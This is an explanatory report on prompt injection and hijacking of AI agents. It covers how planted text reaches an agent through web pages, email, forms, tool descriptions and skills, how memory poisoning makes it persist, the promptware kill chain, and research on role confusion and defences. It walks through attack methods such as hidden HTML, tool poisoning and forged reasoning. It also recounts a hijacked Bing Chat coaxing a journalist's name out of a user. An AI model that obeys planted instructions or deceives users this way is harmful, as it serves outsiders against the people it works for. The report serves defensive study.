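# Prompt injection and agent hijacking: how outsiders can impose goals on deployed AI agents

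## What an AI agent is and what it means to hijack one

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read while working, and the model follows it as though it came from the developer or the user. When language models only answered questions, the usual damage was a wrong or embarrassing answer. Companies now build AI agents by connecting these models to mailboxes, code repositories and payment systems. An attacker can use prompt injection to hijack such an agent, making it send, delete or buy things on the attacker's behalf.

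People have used the word "agent" in many ways. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since it got its name, says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts. A tool is an operation outside the model, such as searching a database or sending an email, that the model may request. A tool call is the model's structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient, subject line or amount. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions and returns the results to the model as more text to read.

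### One turn of the loop

An AI assistant that can read a person's inbox and send mail works in a loop. The developer has written its standing instructions, called the system prompt, and descriptions of two tools, one that fetches messages and one that sends them. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The model reads the instructions and the request and outputs a call to the fetching tool. The surrounding software fetches the messages and adds them to the context window, the text that the model reads at each step. The model then reads the whole context window again, including the messages. Its next output might be the summary, or another call to fetch an older thread that one of the messages refers to. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

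An outsider can reach the agent through the content it fetches. Anyone who knows the email address can put text into the inbox, and when the agent reads it, that text enters the context window alongside the developer's and the user's. Suppose one message contains, below some ordinary business, an instruction asking any assistant that reads it to send a certain email to a certain address. If the model's next output is a call to the sending tool with that address filled in, the attack has worked. The user, who asked for a summary, may still get one. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft study of a defence against such attacks, opens with nearly this case, using a real sample from a corpus of attacks. The undefended model reads the mail and makes the tool call the attacker wanted. The attacker needed no password and never changed the system prompt or the user's request.

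Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the same loop as a function:

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t)$$

Here $T_t$ is the tool call at step $t$, made up of a tool name and its arguments, or nothing if the model makes no call. $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent, $I_{\text{sys}}$ the developer's instructions, $I_u$ the user's request, $H_{t-1}$ the record of earlier calls and their results, and $C_t$ the content that the agent has retrieved from outside. In the inbox case, the adversary cannot alter the agent, the instructions, the request or the tools, and can only add planted text $\delta$ to the genuine content, changing $C_t$ to $C_t \oplus \delta$. The adversary doesn't control most of $C_t$ either, since the other messages in the inbox come from colleagues and banks.

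That is a small share of the input, but it can still change the agent's next action, because that action depends on all four inputs together and models do not reliably distinguish the inputs that carry authority from those that are only material to work on. Whatever the agent reads at one step also becomes part of the history $H$ at the next, so a single planted message can influence every later action in the same task, long after the agent has finished with the inbox.

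### Direct and indirect injection

The attack predates the agents it now threatens. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again when Goodside put a warning before the text that it might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had suggested the same phrase that May.

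The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a classic flaw in websites. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command into the username field can get the database to delete a table. Applications built on GPT-3 similarly pasted the user's text after a fixed prompt. Programs can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in a note he added in April 2023 he called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. The first public case came within days of his original post and involved a recruitment company's Twitter bot that replied to mentions of remote work. Strangers got it to produce nonsense, its own instructions and a threat to overthrow the president.

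Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, gave the attack a second name, "goal hijacking", and measured how often it worked. They used "goal" in a modest sense. An application had some job, such as correcting grammar, and the attack succeeded if the model instead printed a sentence the attacker had chosen. They reported that, across 35 application prompts taken from OpenAI's examples, their better attacks worked in 58.6% of attempts on the most capable version of GPT-3 they tried. Getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions worked in up to 23.6%. Those models are long out of date and the percentages matter only as history, but the narrow original meaning of "goal" is still worth remembering.

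All of these are direct injections, in which the person typing is the attacker and overrides the developer's instructions. In the notation above, the planted text joins $I_u$. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the person typing is innocent and the instructions arrive in something the model looks up. They named this indirect prompt injection. To test it, they built a mock assistant that could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes, and fed it prepared content. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, by placing text in the invisible comments of a web page, which Bing's sidebar would read along with the visible part. The planted text steered the model in both settings. It can also be short. According to a slide from *Compromising LLMs*, Greshake's 2023 talk at the Black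 Hat security conference, about 1% of the context can be enough.

Direct and indirect injections harm different people. A direct injection mostly pits a user against a developer, and a user who hijacks their own assistant can do little that they couldn't do already. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker gains whatever access the user has given the agent. Some cases fall in between. Greshake and colleagues mention people who copy a snippet from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the extra text that came with it. The user enters this text but did not write it, and whose goal the agent ends up serving depends on who wrote the text.

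### Jailbreaks and badly trained models

Jailbreaking is often called prompt injection too, and Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish them. In his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is the attempt to get past the safety filters inside the model itself. Prompt injection targets an application by mixing untrusted text with the developer's trusted prompt, and an attack that doesn't involve this mixing is not prompt injection. For example, a person who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, while a stranger whose email makes an assistant forward an invoice has used prompt injection. The second request contains nothing for a safety filter to block, because forwarding invoices is an ordinary task for an assistant and the only thing wrong is who asked. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*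 (2024), a survey, distinguishes the two by what they disguise. A jailbreak presents a malicious request as a benign one, while an injection presents input as a system-level instruction.

Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of the top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS, both classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Attackers can also use both at once. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but followed similar text when it came from a web page.

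A model may also have bad goals because of its training, which is what people usually mean by misalignment. Perez and Ribeiro used the word differently in an early paper, writing that simple inputs could "misalign" GPT-3. Greshake's talk lists model misalignment, direct injection and indirect injection as separate threats, which seems better because the goals are in different places. A trained goal is in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so it is present in every conversation with every copy of the model, while an injected goal is in a piece of text. When Greshake and colleagues reset their mock assistant after an injection, it behaved normally again until it read a note in which the earlier session had saved part of the attack.

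Susceptibility to injection is a defect, and training has a good deal to do with it. One could argue that any model open to injection is therefore misaligned already, since a model with really good values would notice the outsider's influence and refuse. This argument has some merit, but the defect is a kind of gullibility, and it doesn't determine which goal the agent will end up with. The attacker chooses that goal and can choose a different one in the next attack.

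### How deep a hijacking goes

An agent is hijacked when it takes an action that serves an attacker's aim and that neither the user nor the developer sanctioned. Acting on retrieved text is not always hijacking, because agents are useful partly because they act on what they read, such as a meeting invitation or a list of errands. If a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document, obeying the document is arguably correct, and Russinovich leaves such delegated cases out of his threat model for that reason. Hijackings differ in how much of the agent's behaviour the attacker controls.

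The simplest case is a single wrong action, like the unwanted email in the inbox example. Russinovich calls this a tool hijack, in which the attacker chooses both the tool the agent calls and the content it passes to that tool. Anyone who checks the log will find an email the user never asked for.

An altered parameter is harder to spot. In an example from Ying and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to send a message to a particular person, but planted text makes the assistant send it to someone else. A check of which tools the agent used would not catch this. Dong and colleagues tested a version in which the task stays entirely legitimate and only the contents of the call change. A model had to prepare a product offer for a customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation it could see. A memo in the context, standing in for attacker-influenced content, claimed that the call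 had to include those details for compliance or a similar reason. Across five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, protected details ended up in the call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions. This happened in 40 of the 90 sessions where a stated policy restricted the use of those details. The customers were synthetic and the calls were never sent, so the experiment measures only what models will draft.

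Russinovich gives some reason to doubt that an altered parameter is just a milder tool hijack. In open-weights models, whose internals anyone can inspect, he could find and suppress the tendency to obey a tool hijack while the model was still processing the retrieved text. For altered parameters, his probes detected the decision only as the model was writing the argument. He reports results for the two separately throughout.

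A hijacked agent can also take on a new objective and pursue it over many steps. Greshake and colleagues planted an instruction for Bing Chat to get the user's real name, as a state might do to identify journalists or whistle-blowers. They told the model to be persuasive without raising suspicion but didn't say how. In the session they published, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The model answered, asked whether the user had plans, and then asked about work. When the user said they were a journalist, the model asked what topics they covered and whether they wrote under their own name. Once it had a name and an article, it used both to steer the user towards a link. In tests where the user held back at first, the model could return to the subject later.

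No single message in that conversation looks like an attack, and the attacker did not write the individual steps. The paper concludes that an attacker may only need to outline a goal and can leave the execution to the model. This goes well beyond making GPT-3 print a rude sentence. However, the evidence is a few qualitative demonstrations on an early system, with researchers playing the victim, so it shows that such an attack can happen but not how often.

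An attacker can also change the objective later. In another of their demonstrations, the mock assistant contacted a stand-in for the attacker's server, received new instructions to talk like a pirate, and followed them while answering the user. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, which covers research disclosed to OpenAI in October 2024, describes long-term remote control of individual ChatGPT instances through prompt injection.

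### Power that nobody sanctioned

In this report, an assistant seeks power when it gains or keeps access, resources, influence or copies of itself beyond what the developer and the user sanctioned. Forwarding one invoice to a thief is harmful but doesn't meet this definition. If an assistant pursues a planted objective by collecting passwords or passing the objective on to other assistants, it has started to seek power, regardless of who wrote the objective.

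Worries about power-seeking AI usually concern goals that a system acquires in training, and they often rely on the thesis that very different goals give reason to acquire the same means. Hijacking could lead an agent to seek power even if no sensible developer would set out to build a power-seeking machine, which is a common reason given for not expecting one. Someone who neither built nor runs the agent chooses the injected goal, after the developer has taken whatever care it took over the model's own goals. The Bing Chat session is decent evidence that such goals can reach a deployed agent and that a model will pursue them for several turns. Coaxing a name out of a journalist is much less serious than holding on to access or gathering resources, however. Whether injected goals can lead from one to the other, and so to power that nobody in charge of the agent approved, depends on how long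 an injection lasts, how often models obey, and what their users have allowed them to access.

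## How planted instructions reach an agent and stay with it

An attacker who cannot change the model, the developer's instructions or the user's request has to plant text somewhere the agent will read it. The difficulty depends on who can write there. Whether anyone notices the text depends largely on whether people see what the model sees, which is often not the case.

### Web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let strangers add comments or reviews. A page reaches an agent as HTML, the markup that a browser turns into what a visitor sees. The HTML can also contain programmers' comments, descriptive metadata and text hidden by the page's styling. A browser doesn't display any of these, but software that extracts a page's text for a language model may well keep them.

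*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 22 techniques that the researchers found on live sites. Some attackers shrink the injected text to nothing, colour it like the background or push it off the edge of the screen. Others use a script that assembles the text only after the page has loaded, so a scanner checking the original source misses it. One page, an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments, held 24 separate injection attempts aimed at getting any AI system checking the advertisement to approve it.

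Some attackers leave their instructions visible. Unit 42 also found one in the footer of a site impersonating a betting company, where visitors could read it but probably wouldn't. An attacker may not need to put the instruction on a page at all. In an attack called HashJack, the attacker adds it after the # sign in a link to a legitimate site. An AI browser that reads the whole address takes in the instruction, even though the site itself contains nothing malicious.

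### Email, calendars and forms

Anyone who has a person's email address can send text to their mailbox. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as carriers of hidden instructions. Emails can contain HTML, so attackers can hide text in them the same way they hide it on web pages. Gibney tested this for the security company Forcepoint in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, putting ordinary and injected emails through one summariser, with the criteria for success fixed in advance. The attack worked every time. The test is good evidence that a model reads text the recipient can't see, but little evidence about commercial products, because the summariser had no defences.

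Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection may be possible without any direct input from the user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 attacks on language-model systems. In one, a calendar invitation was enough to get planted text in front of Google Assistant. In another, sharing a document or an invitation with someone set off the attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise without the victim clicking anything.

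Web forms let strangers write into a company's internal databases. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), an account of a white paper by the firm Noma Security, describes one such attack, called ForcedLeak. The attacker's instructions came in through a public enquiry form and were saved as a customer record in Salesforce, a system for managing sales. When an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions. An employee could have read the record first, but the agent was meant to make that unnecessary.

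### Documents and images

Whoever writes a document controls everything in it, and users often give the file to the agent themselves. Unit 42 mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their CVs and academics who hid text in papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems. Human readers see a normal document because the hidden text is the same colour as the background or uses special characters that models can interpret but most applications don't display.

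Images can also carry instructions. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration from October 2023 in which text hidden in a picture steered GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They cite similar work with audio and conclude that any kind of content a model accepts could carry planted instructions. A filter that inspects only text would miss instructions hidden in images or audio.

### Code repositories and logs

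Programmers increasingly let agents work on their code, and on a public project, outsiders can usually add text by reporting a problem or proposing a change. Of the 21 most recent attacks that Brodt and colleagues studied, seven targeted coding assistants. The researchers attribute this to the assistants' ability to run code and their access to credentials. The planted text arrived in bug reports, work tickets, chat messages and source code.

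Attackers can also plant instructions in places that a maintainer is less likely to read than a bug report. Help Net Security describes an attack in which Cursor, a coding tool, fetched documentation for a software library that contained instructions, while the developer saw ordinary coding help. Few people would think to read metadata, let alone distrust it, but another attack put instructions in the metadata of a Docker image, a packaged piece of software. They took effect when Docker's own assistant inspected the image.

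Error logs are open to the same abuse in principle. If a server copies a visitor's request word for word into its log, the visitor can put text in front of any agent that later searches the log for a fault, even though the log's owner never invited anyone to write in it.

### Tool descriptions and tool servers

An agent also reads descriptions of its tools. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how these tools reach the model. The user finds a tool server in a registry and adds it to a configuration file. The application then fetches the names, parameters and descriptions of the server's tools, merges them into one list and sends the list to the model with the user's request.

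The server's publisher writes those descriptions, and the model reads them before it calls any tool. The procedure does not require the user to look at them. A description can therefore inject instructions even if the agent never uses the tool, an attack known as tool poisoning.

A server can also become malicious after an agent starts using it. According to Help Net Security, some setups fetch the newest version of a server each time the agent loads, so a publisher can win trust with a harmless version and then replace it with a malicious one. An outsider can sometimes impersonate a server by buying a host name that agents still use to reach it. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports an Ox Security study of 15,465 tool servers. Of the 5,095 distinct host names the company analysed, over 2% no longer led anywhere, and some of those were for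 sale.

### Installable skills

A skill is a package of written instructions that an agent follows to do a particular job, often with scripts and reference documents attached. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025, each skill also has a description that helps the agent decide when to use it (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*). Users can install skills written by strangers.

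Skills don't fit the usual account of prompt injection well, because users install them for the agent to follow. A user who installs a skill, like one who tells an agent to follow a document, delegates authority to its author, usually without checking what the author wrote. I'd still call a malicious skill an injection, because the user approved what the listing promised, such as a spreadsheet helper, and not the extra instructions inside it.

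Reading a skill before installing it may not be enough to protect a careful user. Snyk, a security company, treats skills that load remote instructions while running as a separate risk, because those instructions can change after the user checks them. Noma's researchers think skills resist silent replacement fairly well, because most are static files that users update by hand. But AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that an attacker could replace a trusted plugin, another kind of add-on, with a malicious one in four major coding agents, which would then install it automatically. AIR sells scanners for such add-ons, so its claim deserves some caution.

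Estimates of how many skills are unsafe vary widely with the definition. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the marketplace ClawHub and reported critical security problems in 534 of them, about 13%. Human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious, just under 2% of those scanned. The malicious count is lower because a skill can also be dangerous through carelessness, for instance by fetching untrusted web pages. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) sorts the threats into eight categories after a manual review of hundreds of skills, and scans for both vulnerable and malicious behaviour.

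### What scans of the wild have found

Several companies have tried to measure how common planted text is. In April 2026, Google published a broad scan of the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers first searched for phrases typical of known injections, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the results. The later steps mattered because most pages containing such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

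Much of what remained was fairly tame. Google found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, and attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete a user's files. Google thought the deletion example it showed was unlikely to succeed, and it saw no significant amount of the advanced attacks researchers published in 2025.

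The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. People tend to repeat this figure, but it is hard to interpret, partly because Google gave no absolute counts. The rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. Google also didn't say whether it adjusted for snapshot size, which could matter because snapshots range from 2 to 3 billion pages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss attacks that use new wording. I think the scan supports Google's modest conclusion that people are experimenting, but not much more.

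In the same week, Forcepoint published its own findings in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, for which Sewani picked out ten live examples after searching for four common phrases. One was written to make an agent with payment access send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained a command to delete what looked like a backup directory. Several others seem less sinister than Sewani suggests. One was an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking competitions for the secret that players have to find. Another was a request for a poem about corn, with a claim that the copyright owner had forbidden any other answer, which looks more like a site owner's protest against AI scraping. The post documents no agent that obeyed, although Sewani concludes that every case ends in a real-world action.

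The PayPal page also appears in Unit 42's report, so combining the two collections would count it twice. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took similar wording on several sites as a sign of shared tools.

Software registries may be a more serious problem than web pages. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs on installation or import. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning,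 44% contained instructions to send data out, and 0% contained code that runs on installation or import. Attackers who target skills apparently use instructions where they might once have used code.

These percentages are shares of flagged components, so they don't mean that 26% of all skills contain an injection. The published account doesn't give the number flagged. Ox also reports that 82% of the servers, presumably meaning the malicious ones, were already malicious in the first version it observed. If so, comparing each new version with an earlier clean one would catch only a minority of them.

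None of these counts measures hijackings. For planted text to succeed, an agent has to read it, the extraction software has to keep it, the model has to follow it, and the agent needs permission to take the action it describes. The advertisement with 24 injections was a real attempt to fool a deployed ad-checking system, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against one. A crude scan for text addressed to AI could well also flag Unit 42's own article, which opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational.

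The counts could also understate the harm. A scan of public pages doesn't cover private mailboxes, and one successful email attack matters more than a thousand failed attempts on web pages. Victims may also not recognise an attack. Noma's researchers point out that a company can see that an agent loaded a skill and that a file was later deleted, but can only guess which instruction connected the two.

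### How an injection outlasts the page

An injection can take effect when the agent first reads the page or message, or at any later step, because the text stays in the agent's history for the rest of the task.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, tested how much this matters with AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks with injections planted in the tool results. They used an agent without defences and grouped the test cases by the number of steps and by the step at which the agent first encountered the injection. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in each group.

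| Steps in the task | Met at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

Early injections succeed much more often, which the paper attributes to their having more opportunities. The zeros may be less informative than they look. If the researchers counted the steps of the attacked runs, an agent that met the injection at its last step had no later step in which to obey it. Successful attacks would also lengthen a run, moving it into a lower row. The drop from 60.53% to 15.38% is harder to explain this way, because an agent at the second of four steps still has time to act. In three-step tasks, however, the same drop is much smaller, from 40.26% to 35.00%. I think the experiment is decent evidence that lingering text helps the attacker, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact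 ratios.

This all happens within one task. When the task ends, the software normally discards the context window, and the injection with it. To affect later tasks, the injected text has to get into something the agent will load again.

### Memory, settings and skills

Many assistants now have long-term memory, which carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways planted text can return. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in an email, document or calendar entry and returns when the agent looks something up and finds that text relevant. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in a store that the software loads every time, such as ChatGPT's "memories" or Gemini's "saved information", so it returns whatever the user asks about.

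Suppose an assistant reads a web page that says the user likes copies of all invoices to go to a certain address, and saves this to memory. When the user asks it to handle an invoice the next week, it finds the preference among genuine ones about meeting times and writing style. A cautious model might have ignored a stranger's text on a web page, but in memory the same text looks like something the user once said. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the IT firm Conscia recommends recording where each memory came from and when. Without such a record, neither the model nor the user can easily tell the planted preference from the rest.

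Planted instructions can also persist through configuration files. An application that uses MCP reads a file that lists the tool servers to connect to. If a hijacked agent can edit that file, it can add the attacker's server, whose descriptions will then enter the context in later sessions. Brodt and colleagues classify attacks on the coding assistants Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf as retrieval-independent, the same class as poisoned memory. Instructions planted in a skill persist without such an edit, because the user has already installed the skill and the agent will load its instructions whenever a relevant task comes up.

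An instruction stored in an agent's memory can affect every later task, including tasks with better data or more powerful tools, whereas an instruction in a single email can exploit only what the agent is doing when it reads the email. The attacker can therefore plant a standing objective, such as a rule about what to do whenever invoices, passwords or contracts come up, and the agent works out how to apply it each time. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance when an opportunity will arise, or be present when it does.

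Repetition also helps an attack that usually fails. Suppose that a model follows a piece of planted text on 2% of readings and that the readings are independent. The chance that it obeys at least once in $n$ readings is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

which comes to about 64% for fifty readings. Real readings are not independent, since a model that ignored a sentence yesterday will probably ignore it in a similar task today, so the true figure would usually be lower. Brodt and colleagues write that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees reactivation. That is true in the sense that the model will read the text again, but it may still disregard it, and the user may find the entry and delete it.

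An attacker can also save an instruction to check an outside source for new orders. In an October 2024 demonstration, the instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory was to keep fetching commands from issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could then change the objective by editing a web page, without injecting anything again. Security professionals call this command and control. Skills that load remote instructions while running could give their authors the same power.

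### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, think that attacks like these resemble malware more than they resemble SQL injection. They propose the name "promptware" and describe it with a kill chain, a term that security specialists use for the stages of an intrusion. The chain has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text enters the context window.
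2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past a restriction, usually by jailbreaking it.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model looks for files, tools and places to store text.
4. Persistence: the text settles somewhere the agent will read again.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
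7. Actions on objective: the agent steals, pays, deletes or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

An attack can skip stages, including the jailbreak if the attacker asks only for something ordinary. The hijacked model can do reconnaissance after the break-in, rather than before it as in a conventional intrusion, so the attacker may not need to know in advance which system will read the text. The paper treats persistence as a precondition for command and control, since an agent that retains nothing from the attacker won't go back for more instructions.

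The 36 cases date from February 2023 to January 2026, and none has more than five stages. The three from 2023 have two or three stages each. The paper's tables list 22 attacks with four or more stages, seven from 2024 and the rest from later, though the abstract gives the figure as at least 21. The paper presents this increase as evidence that prompt injection has grown into a multistep form of malware.

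I find the seven stages more convincing than the trend. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who tend to publish what is new, and a simple two-stage attack stopped being new in 2023. The count of persistent cases is also generous. Of the 17 in the paper's table, nine are retrieval-dependent, which can mean little more than that a malicious email stayed in the mailbox. Six are retrieval-independent, which is closer to what most people would mean by a lasting infection.

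Command and control through prompts is rarer still, appearing in only two of 36 cases. One is the ChatGPT demonstration, and the other, against Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026, lasted for a single session. Several other attacks used an injection to run code and then installed ordinary remote-control software, so wiping the agent's memory would not have removed the attacker from the machine.

Kasabji says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations have come from security researchers, which fits the record as far as outsiders can tell. He expects attackers to adopt it as a quiet way of staying inside a system, because poisoned memory needs no running program that defenders could find. By contrast, Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills in a public marketplace, and a skill stays with an agent until somebody removes it.

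## Why models follow planted instructions, and how often

Someone who opened a stranger's email and found an order to forward last month's invoices would question the stranger's right to give it. A language model has trouble judging whether an instruction comes from someone with that right, partly because of the form in which it receives text and partly because developers have trained it to follow instructions.

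### One stream of text

A language model reads its whole context window as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Special markers label each part with a role, such as system, user or tool. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that these markers are only a convention. The markers sit in the same sequence as the text they label, and nothing in the architecture strictly isolates one part from another. The model predicts each new token from everything before it, including any text a stranger put on a web page the model has read.

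The markers therefore affect a model's behavior only as much as training teaches it to respect them. A model first learns from a vast amount of ordinary text, and developers then train it further to do what people ask. This later training makes the model useful by rewarding it for following instructions across a huge range of tasks and wordings, but it doesn't automatically teach the model to follow only instructions with the right marker in front. An agent also can't ignore what its tools return, because it needs the address in the email or the price on the page to do its job, so it has to use that content without obeying instructions planted in it.

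Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately. The program sends a command with gaps in it, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the gaps with the visitor's data. Even a perfect SQL command in the username field is then treated as a username, and the same holds for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A language model never settles the command in this way, because it interprets every passage in light of the others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has argued that prompt injection may therefore have no equivalent fix, which could make it worse than SQL injection.

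Deng and colleagues automated an attack that puts imitation markers into outside content, so that the model treats what follows as a new turn of the conversation. Conventional software can fix part of the problem by searching retrieved pages for a model's reserved markers and removing them, but an attacker may not need the markers at all.

### How a model judges who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models tell roles apart. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: the system, the user, the model's private reasoning, its answers, and tool output. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity, to predict which marker surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could only learn the marker's effect on that activity.

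The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's text, in which case the probability of the user role was only 2%. The probe apparently detects the same signal in text that sounds like reasoning as in text marked as reasoning, and its result follows the style when style and markers conflict. The same happened when the researchers took text that sounds like a user and marked it as tool output, which is how an indirect injection arrives. In three models, the probe still gave that text a 79% to 88% probability of being the user's.

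This trace also predicts whether an attack will succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues also built a stronger attack on the same principle by adding forged reasoning, written in the model's own style, that justified obeying the planted command. Without the forged reasoning, the command succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one. With it, the rate was 56% to 70%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, so success evidently didn't depend on the quality of the argument. When the researchers had the forged reasoning rewritten to make the same argument in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

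The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that style causes role confusion, although a rewrite can change more than style. Role confusion may not be the whole explanation, however. Russinovich found that the internal signal for role affected whether one model followed injections, but had no such effect in another. Some models may represent a passage as tool output and still follow the instructions in it.

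Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It may perceive that the text came from a tool, in which case the wording shouldn't matter, or it may have memorised what attacks usually look like, so that a new kind of attack can get through. Both produce the same score on a test made of familiar attacks. A model may also refuse a request that is plainly harmful whoever makes it, such as an open bid for power.

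### How AgentDojo keeps score

AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Wen and colleagues measured lingering injections, is also the usual test for defences. It has 97 user tasks in four suites, each with its own simulated data and tools, such as a bank account and a payment tool. Each test case pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, which is something an attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The test puts the attacker's text in data that the agent will fetch, and a program then checks what the agent did.

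He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the scoring in terms of two checks on a completed run. $\Phi_u$ is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_{adv}$ does the same for the attacker's task. If $\tau_i$ is a clean run and $\tau'_i$ a run with an injection, the scores over $N$ runs are

$$\text{benign utility} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_u(\tau_i)$$

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_u(\tau'_i)$$

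$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_{adv}(\tau'_i)$$

An attack success rate means little without the other two scores. An agent that stops whenever it encounters anything odd will have a rate of zero but be useless. An agent can also complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so a user who asked it to pay a bill sees the bill paid and has no reason to suspect anything.

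The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With one attempt at each test case, the rate is the share of attempts that worked. With a hundred attempts at each case, it is usually the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked. An agent with a 5% rate in a hundred-attempt test is therefore far more resistant than one with a 5% rate in a one-attempt test.

### Training a model to resist

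Developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and tool output ranks last, to be used as information but never followed as instructions. The model learns from examples to follow the higher-ranked source when sources conflict. The probe results suggest a weakness in this approach, because a model that has learned to rank users above web pages may still mistake text from a web page for the user's.

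Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model, keep the injections that work and train the model on them. One method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer records what the model does on a clean task and trains it to take the same actions when the injection is present. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts for itself and receives a reward for each run of

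$$r = \Phi_u(\tau')\,(1 - \Phi_{adv}(\tau'))$$

This is 1 only if the model finishes the user's task and leaves the attacker's undone.

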